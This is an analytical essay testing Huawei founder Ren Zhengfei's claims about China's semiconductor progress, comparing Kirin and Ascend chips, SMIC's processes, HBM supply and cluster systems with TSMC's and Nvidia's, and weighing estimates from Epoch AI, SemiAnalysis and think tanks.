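Raimondo told a House committee in September 2023 that she was upset by the news, but that her department had no evidence that China could make 7 nm chips "at scale." She may have been right about the evidence at the time, three weeks after the launch, but later shipments undermined her reassurance. In the first quarter of 2024, Huawei shipped 11.7 million phones in China and led the market there for the first time in more than three years, according to the research firm Canalys. Not all of those phones had the new chip, but SMIC was plainly producing far more than samples. In April 2024 Raimondo changed her argument,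 telling CBS that the chip was years behind American ones and that this showed the controls were working.

Her second argument was better. The Kirin 9000S was made with a less advanced process than its 2020 predecessor, the Kirin 9000, which TSMC made at 5 nm. Apple released an iPhone with a 3 nm processor in September 2023, a few weeks after the Mate 60 Pro went on sale. SMIC was about five years behind TSMC, counting from the first phones with 7 nm chips in 2018.

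TechInsights has since examined several of the Kirin chips that followed:

- Kirin 9010 (April 2024): the same 7 nm-class process as the 9000S.
- Kirin 9020 (late 2024): the same process again, with a larger chip.
- Kirin X90 (2025), for laptops: also the same, despite speculation that SMIC had reached 5 nm.
- Kirin 9030 (late 2025): a newer and denser SMIC process, but still substantially less dense than the 5 nm processes of TSMC and Samsung.

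TSMC started mass production at 5 nm in 2020, so although SMIC had made progress, it was still at least five years behind at the end of 2025.

The chips also cost more. In February 2024 the *Financial Times* reported that SMIC charged 40% to 50% more than TSMC for its most advanced processes, and that its yield, the share of chips that work, was less than a third of TSMC's. The newspaper relied on anonymous sources, and SMIC has probably improved since. But extra passes through the machines would raise costs even at a foundry with TSMC's skill.

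Huawei made an advanced phone again, the Mate 60 Pro, which some people, including some of its own executives, had believed in 2020 it could never do. It also fell back on its own chips, as Ren had promised, after a gap of about three years. But the phone did not show that China had caught up, or that it could make such chips at a price that a company with access to TSMC would choose to pay.

### What did Ren tell Xi Jinping?

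On February 17, 2025, Ren was one of six company founders who addressed Xi at a meeting with private businesses. State media at first released only Xi's remarks, but that Friday the *People's Daily* published a summary of what the founders had said. Goh reported for Reuters that, according to the summary, Ren told Xi that worries about a "lack of core and soul" had eased. A former technology minister coined that phrase in 1999 to lament that China had no chips ("core") or operating systems ("soul") of its own. Ren also reportedly said that a greater China would "rise faster."

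A much darker version had already spread on Chinese social media. In the supposed leak, Ren called the next five years a "window of life and death" for Chinese technology and its successes so far "superficial," according to Trivium China's *Huawei founder says China tech sector in danger* (2025). Trivium, a research firm, warned that it could not verify the text.

The best-known number from the meeting, a 70% self-sufficiency goal, is no better established. In *Huawei's ‘Spare Tyre 2.0’ and the Limits of US Sanctions*, Masashi Umehara, a visiting fellow at the British defense think tank RUSI, wrote that Ren had reportedly announced a "Spare Tyre 2.0" plan with 2,000 Chinese firms to reach 70% self-sufficiency across the supply chain by 2028. Umehara called this a public-facing statement, although the official summary of the speech came out only days later and in edited form. His paraphrase,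 in which Huawei will rebuild the "ecosystem" in critical sectors such as semiconductors, is very close to a line in the leaked speech, so the 70% goal probably comes from the same unverified text and should not count as separate evidence for it. It is also unclear what the 70% would measure. Huawei could source 70% of its parts by number within China long before it reached 70% by value, and the remaining 30% could include the machines that every chip depends on.

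The cheerful and gloomy versions are compatible, because Ren often mixes optimism with warnings and could have told Xi both that the worst was over and that the next five years were dangerous. The *People's Daily* had good reason to print only the encouraging part, and a forger could easily have imitated Ren's warnings. Only the "core and soul" remark has an identifiable publisher, and in it Ren said only that the worries had eased.

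### Did the sanctions help China?

Ren has since gone further and presented the sanctions as a favor. In October 2026 he asked the *New York Times* to thank Trump and mentioned the "Trump Corridor," which Stan says is Huawei executives' name for a gilded hallway at headquarters. A few months earlier, Xu Zhijun, the rotating chairman, had thanked the US government for enabling China's chip industry to grow, as Udinmwen (2026) reported in *Huawei executive credits bans for accelerating domestic chip independence*.

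While Huawei could buy from TSMC, it had little reason to give SMIC its best designs. Once sanctions cut off that supply, SMIC gained a large customer that would accept lower yields and pay higher prices while the foundry learned. Huawei's investment arm, Hubble, has also put money into more than 60 Chinese semiconductor companies, according to RUSI. Demand for Huawei's chips has grown too, with chip revenue on course to rise by 60% in 2026, to about $12 billion, according to China Money Network's *Huawei Chip Revenue Surges Despite American Export Controls* (2026). The lack of American competition explains some of that growth.

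But Huawei began preparing before the sanctions. Umehara traced the spare-tyre strategy to the early 2000s, after a plan to sell the company to Motorola fell through in 2003. Huawei set up HiSilicon in 2004 and Hubble a month before the blacklisting. The Chinese government was also already paying to build up a domestic chip industry. Sanctions sped up an existing policy, but nobody can say with confidence by how much.

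Ren's thanks are also hard to reconcile with what he told the students in 2024, when he said he envied Chinese companies that had escaped sanctions. Judging by Huawei's accounts, he seems to have been more candid then. If its revenue had grown by only 5% a year after 2020, it would have reached about 1,140 billion yuan in 2025, roughly 30% more than the actual figure. Huawei also has an interest in persuading Americans that the controls are self-defeating, since it would benefit if they were lifted.

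Umehara accepted much of Ren's story but drew the opposite lesson from it. He counted about 160 Huawei-related organizations on the Entity List by October 2025. He argued that listing them one at a time was nearing its limits, because when one was blocked, another could take over its work. He wanted the United States and its allies to restrict more of what Chinese chipmakers buy, including the extremely pure materials and chemicals used in advanced production. He hoped only to delay China, since he thought stopping it might be unrealistic.

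The record of the Kirin chips fits that modest aim fairly well. The controls did not destroy Huawei or keep it out of advanced phones, but SMIC did not close its gap with TSMC between 2023 and 2025. A weakness of Umehara's proposal is that he considered what wider controls would cost the countries that supply the materials, but not whether they would push Chinese firms to develop substitutes, as the loss of TSMC pushed Huawei toward SMIC.

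## Are Ascend chips as competitive as Ren says?

SMIC's lag may hurt Huawei less in AI than it did in phones, because a data center can link thousands of processors while a phone has room for only one main processor. Ren relied on this difference in his June 2025 interview with the *People's Daily*, saying that Huawei's single chips were a generation behind but that "stacking and clustering" brought its results level with the state of the art.

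Both statements could be true, though Schneider saw a tension between them. Training or running a large AI model mostly involves multiplying big tables of numbers, and engineers can split that work among many processors. Three chips that are each a third as fast as a rival chip can together keep up with it if they exchange data quickly enough. Huawei calls this cluster computing.

Ren used two different standards, though. Early in the interview, he said clusters were good enough for practical applications, but by the end he said they matched the best in the world, which is much harder to show.

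### One generation behind?

In mid-2025 Huawei's best AI chip was the Ascend 910C, and Nvidia's was the B200. *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) puts the 910C's peak speed at 752 trillion 16-bit operations per second, a third of the B200's 2,250 trillion. The H100, from Nvidia's previous generation, reaches 989 trillion, which makes the 910C about three-quarters as fast on paper. The Chinese AI developer DeepSeek found it about 60% as fast as the H100 in its own tests. Ren's estimate of "one generation" was close, if a little generous. Blablová and Rahman expected China to stay "at least one generation behind."

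*China's AI Chip Deficit* (2025), a December report from the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, found a larger gap of about five times. Most of the difference between the estimates comes from how they treat numerical precision. The fivefold figure counts the speed of Nvidia's newest chips with 4-bit numbers, a format the 910C does not support natively.

Ren's claim no longer held in 2026. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI hardware, found that the new Ascend 950 performs about half as many 8-bit operations per second as Nvidia's H100, which began shipping in 2022. Nvidia's B300, released in 2025, is nearly seven times as fast as the 950 with 4-bit numbers. Epoch AI expects Huawei to stay three to four years behind until at least 2030. The first Ascend chip likely to come close to Nvidia's B200 is the 970, due in late 2028, four years after the B200.

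Huawei's 950 has two processor dies, or pieces of silicon, of about 400 square millimeters each, while the two in its predecessor, the 910C, are about 665 each. Defects occur more or less at random across a silicon wafer, so a larger die is more likely to contain one. Epoch AI thinks Huawei chose smaller dies because it now depends much more on SMIC, whose process is less mature than TSMC's.

The Council on Foreign Relations pointed out that, by Huawei's own roadmap, the 950 would have less total processing power than the 910C. That comparison is a bit harsh, because the 950 supports 8-bit and 4-bit formats that the 910C lacks and may well be faster on models that use them. But by the council's measure the new chip is about a third weaker, which is hard to reconcile with Huawei keeping pace one generation behind.

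Huawei compares better on price. The 950DT, the version of the chip with faster memory, has no authoritative price, but Epoch AI assumed $20,000, compared with roughly $40,000 for a B300. At those prices, Nvidia offers 3.4 times as much computing per dollar, but the two chips offer equal memory bandwidth per dollar, which is the rate at which a processor can read from its memory for each dollar spent. A chatbot's chips have to read the model from memory repeatedly as it writes an answer, so bandwidth often matters more than computing speed.

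### Can a cluster make up the difference?

Huawei's best evidence for Ren's second claim is the CloudMatrix 384, a system of 384 Ascend 910Cs spread over 16 racks. Nvidia's equivalent, the NVL72, fits 72 chips into one rack. Multiplying out Blablová and Rahman's figures for each chip, and adding Epoch AI's for the links between them, gives this comparison:

| | CloudMatrix 384 | NVL72 with B200s |
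|---|---|---|
| Chips | 384 | 72 |
| Peak 16-bit operations per second | 289 quadrillion | 162 quadrillion |
| Rated power of the chips alone | 269 kW | 72 kW |
| Link speed per chip | 0.4 TB/s | 0.9 TB/s |

On paper, Huawei's system is about 1.8 times as fast as Nvidia's, so Ren was right that enough weaker chips can match a state-of-the-art machine. But Huawei needs more than five times as many chips, which together draw 3.7 times as much power, before counting cooling and network equipment. For each operation, the 910C uses about twice as much electricity as the B200. China can probably accept the higher power use, which makes the system more expensive to run but not impractical. In the same interview, Ren listed ample electricity among the country's advantages.

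The network becomes a bigger problem as clusters grow. In both the CloudMatrix and the NVL72, all the chips can send data at full speed at once. Huawei's next system, the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, links 8,192 chips, and Epoch AI found that Huawei could not preserve this property at that size. Data going to a distant chip must pass through shared links, which can become congested. Huawei advertises how much data each chip can put into the network, but not how much can cross from one half of the system to the other, so outsiders cannot tell how well the system would perform on a job that uses every chip.

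This design suits some jobs, such as running "mixture of experts" models. Many large models are of this type, with many specialized parts but only a few used for each word. Engineers can spread the parts across a large cluster, and slow links do less harm because the messages between the parts are tiny.

Software also affects how much of a chip's theoretical performance customers get. Epoch AI cited a test in which the same Nvidia rack produced nearly five times as much text per chip with one program for running models as with another. Nvidia's software, CUDA, has been used and refined for many more years than CANN, Huawei's equivalent. According to Blablová and Rahman, developers often describe CANN as unstable and poorly documented, and Huawei has sent teams of engineers to big customers to help them move their code.

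More chips also mean more breakdowns. If every chip is equally likely to fail on a given day, a 384-chip system will have more than five times as many failures as a 72-chip rack. The CloudMatrix also needs optical links between racks, which fail too. Epoch AI found too little evidence from systems in everyday use to conclude that Huawei's engineering makes up for its weaker chips.

### Too few chips

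A customer with enough money can buy a CloudMatrix, which on paper has at least as much computing power as one of Nvidia's Blackwell racks. But linking chips does not increase the number China has, so it cannot close the gap for the country as a whole.

Epoch AI estimated that Huawei would make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 and Nvidia 5.9 million. To compare them, it converted both totals into H100-equivalents, the number of H100s with the same computing power on paper. The average Huawei chip has the computing power of about 0.6 of an H100, and the average Nvidia chip about 3.9. Huawei's output is therefore 880,000 H100-equivalents, or 3.8% of Nvidia's 23 million. Even at the extremes of Epoch AI's uncertainty ranges, the share reaches only 6%.

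Huawei would have to make about 39 million a year to equal Nvidia's total with the same mix of chips. The Council on Foreign Relations also estimated that, on assumptions it considered very aggressive, Huawei could build fewer than 5,000 CloudMatrix systems and about 600 SuperPoDs by 2027, while Nvidia would build almost 300,000 racks.

H100-equivalents don't account for memory, networks or software, which for now probably makes Huawei look more competitive than it is, because its software is weaker. Huawei's gap is smaller in memory bandwidth, however. Epoch AI estimated that if Huawei had used only Chinese-made HBM in 2026, Nvidia would have produced nearly 200 times as much computing power but only 71 times as much memory bandwidth. The 3.8% figure also compares Huawei with Nvidia rather than China with the United States. It omits other Chinese designers, such as Cambricon, and Nvidia's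 American competitors, and Chinese firms can also use Nvidia chips that they already own or rent abroad.

Some critics have made the gap between Huawei and its American competitors look larger than it is. *U.S. Semiconductors and China’s AI Military Ambitions*, from Perry World House, a policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, puts Huawei's output below 1% of those competitors' computing capacity. But that figure covers only 750,000 of Huawei's newest chips, half the number that Epoch AI expects the company to make in 2026.

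Several of these critics also have a stake in defending the export controls. The council's report argued for keeping them. Chris McGuire, who made a similar case in ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment*, worked on technology at the National Security Council under President Biden, whose administration wrote many of the rules. Their conclusion is still hard to dispute, because even if Huawei made five times as many chips as Epoch AI estimates, its output would be less than a fifth of Nvidia's.

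### Whose chips are they?

In the 2025 interview, Ren did not mention how much of Huawei's best AI chip, the 910C, was foreign. Huawei designed the chip, which came within about a generation of Nvidia's, but according to Epoch AI, a teardown found processor dies from Taiwan's TSMC and high-bandwidth memory from South Korea's Samsung and SK Hynix.

*Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, estimated that Huawei had obtained more than 2.9 million Ascend dies from TSMC in violation of export controls. Investigators found that chips TSMC had made for Sophgo, a Chinese firm, matched a die in an Ascend processor. Sophgo has denied doing business with Huawei. TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo, reported the matter and said it had followed the rules.

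China bought much of the memory legally. Patel and colleagues counted 13 million stacks of HBM, enough for about 1.6 million 910Cs. Samsung shipped 7 million of those stacks in December 2024, after the United States announced controls on HBM but before they took effect.

Because of these stockpiles, the best-known official estimate of Huawei's output may be too low. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls at the Commerce Department, told Congress that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. Patel and colleagues at SemiAnalysis called that number "significantly off the mark" and expected 805,000. Epoch AI later estimated 800,000, but it used some SemiAnalysis data, so the two estimates are not fully independent.

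If Kessler meant all the chips Huawei would produce, his estimate was too low by a factor of about four. If he meant only those China could make without foreign parts, the 800,000 figure isn't comparable, and his estimate was probably too high, because Chinese companies had hardly begun to produce HBM.

The Council on Foreign Relations also seems to have misread the evidence. It wrote that SemiAnalysis expected only 200,000 to 300,000 finished chips in 2025, but the firm had forecast 805,000 three months earlier. Patel and colleagues' range of 250,000 to 300,000 was for the number of 910Cs that Chinese HBM could support in 2026. As a result, the council treated 800,000 chips in 2025 as an extreme assumption, double the highest public estimate, when it was close to SemiAnalysis's forecast. The mistake does little to weaken the council's argument, since Huawei reached only about 5% of Nvidia's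 computing power that year even with 800,000 chips.

Patel and colleagues made a worse forecast for 2026. They expected Huawei's output to fall once foreign HBM ran out, and dismissed slower kinds of memory as unsuitable for leading AI models. Huawei used slower memory anyway, in a version of the 950 called the 950PR. Epoch AI's estimate for 2026 breaks down as follows:

| Chip | Number | Likely source of memory |
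|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory, probably Chinese |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Korean HBM, stockpiled or smuggled |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM |

About two-thirds of these chips could have Chinese memory, so Huawei is much more self-reliant than it was in 2025. But it has given up performance to achieve this. The 950PR has half the memory bandwidth of the 910C, and Huawei markets it for prefill, the stage when a model reads the user's prompt, which needs less bandwidth than writing the answer.

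Epoch AI expects the stockpile of foreign HBM to run out in 2026. If Huawei then had only Chinese HBM, its output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much HBM as Chinese producers could supply it in 2028, which Epoch AI considers implausible, its output would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's.

### Are customers choosing Ascend?

Huawei's chip sales are the best evidence for Ren's claim. If all of the $12 billion in chip revenue expected for 2026 came from Epoch AI's figure of 1.5 million chips, the average price would be about $8,000 a chip, a fifth of the price of Nvidia's B300. Chinese firms are buying Ascend chips in large numbers, but the low price suggests they know the chips are weaker than Nvidia's.

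Nvidia's collapse in China is weaker evidence of Ascend's quality. Jensen Huang said Nvidia's share of the market there had fallen to zero by October 2025, but Beijing was already pressing companies not to buy even the H20, a less powerful chip that Washington allowed. In December the Trump administration agreed to let Nvidia sell China the more powerful H200. A fair test of demand for Ascend would need customers who could buy either Huawei's or Nvidia's chips, and Epoch AI reported that Chinese AI labs still choose Nvidia's when they can get them.

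DeepSeek's experience fits this pattern. It tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips but could not complete a training run, even with help from Huawei engineers, and went back to Nvidia. The Information also reported in 2025 that some Ascend chips had overheated. By 2026 DeepSeek was working with Huawei to adapt its models to Ascend chips, according to Stan. That is a success for Huawei, but adapting a finished model to a chip is much easier than training a new one on it. Training can require thousands of chips to work together for weeks, so faults and slow links do more damage.

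Training on Chinese chips is possible. The Chinese company iFlytek reportedly did it for a language model it released in January 2024. But Blablová and Rahman examined 130 Chinese language models from 2017 to 2024 and found that developers had trained more than 90% of them on Western hardware.

### Ren's forecasts

In November 2025, a Princeton doctoral student asked Ren how Huawei would overcome its long-term shortage of computing resources. Ren replied that "a compute surplus will be inevitable," according to the minutes in Huawei's *A Library Talk in the Lecture Hall at the Lianqiu Lake Campus* (2025). He reasoned that computing power was certain to grow, but he admitted that nobody could say where the demand for it would come from or predict that demand accurately. If demand is that uncertain, a surplus is uncertain too, so Ren's reasoning does not support calling it inevitable.

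The predicted glut has not arrived. DeepSeek said the following month that access to computing power was its biggest constraint, and in 2026 Epoch AI still described computing power as scarce for Chinese AI labs. A glut could still come if companies stop buying. But a surplus of American chips would do little for Chinese firms that cannot buy them, and the student had asked about the restrictions on Huawei.

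Ren's next prediction was about chip design. In July 2026 he called Tau Scaling "the only path forward for Huawei to break the siege," according to Chinese state media cited in *Huawei's Tau Scaling Law* (Cao, 2026). Tau is the time a system spends moving and processing data, which Huawei wants to reduce through better chips, networks and software. That covers nearly everything a chip company could do, so the claim is almost impossible to refute. Ren was modest about it, saying Huawei was "simply finding a viable road" while other manufacturers had several to choose from.

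LogicFolding, the part of the plan that outsiders can test, splits a processor's circuits between two or more bonded layers of silicon. This fits more transistors into the same area without EUV lithography and shortens the path of some signals, which can travel between layers instead of across the chip. Huawei reported that its first phone chip built this way, in 2026, had 54% more transistors per square millimeter. It also reported 41% less power use and a 13% higher top speed, but at different settings, so a phone cannot have both at once.

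AI chips will be much harder to fold. Suppose that 70% of 137-square-millimeter phone dies have no defects. At the same defect rate, only 12% of 800-square-millimeter AI dies, about the largest a foundry can print, would have none (0.7 to the power of 800/137). Both layers of a stack have to work, so about half of the phone stacks would succeed but only 1% or 2% of the large AI ones. Stacks of smaller dies, the size of the 950's, would succeed around 12% of the time, and testing dies before bonding them would avoid some of the waste. Heat is also a problem, since a phone chip draws perhaps 10 watts and an AI chip hundreds. Ren told the students in 2025 that heat was the biggest challenge for chips.

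Huawei does not plan to use LogicFolding in an Ascend chip until 2030. It aims to match the transistor density of a 1.4 nm process by 2031, but it would do this by stacking larger transistors, which would still use more power and cost more to make. Nvidia reportedly plans to stack 1.6 nm-class dies in 2028.

In August 2026, Huawei's chief semiconductor scientist warned that Nvidia and other Western chip companies were approaching insurmountable physical limits (Zhang, 2026, *Western chip giants could hit their limits*, in the state-owned *China Daily*). Even if they are, Nvidia can also stack chips, and the chips it stacks will be denser than Huawei's.

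Ren's boldest forecast, in October 2026, was that China would eventually overtake the United States in chips. He gave no date, so a current shortfall can't prove him wrong. Epoch AI also thought Huawei might catch up one day, but probably not by 2030. It estimated that even if Chinese memory production grew very rapidly, Huawei would make the equivalent of 12 to 18 million H100s in 2030, less than a fifth of what Epoch expects Nvidia to make in 2028.

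China does have some advantages in the longer term. It has decades of experience in packaging chips, and American controls do not cover much of the equipment for bonding two layers together, though they do cover some of the tools Huawei would need to raise its yields and add more layers. An earlier test of Ren's optimism will come with the Ascend 960, due in late 2027, and the 970 a year later. Huawei has promised that each will double its predecessor's performance, and it will have to find enough memory to make them in large numbers.
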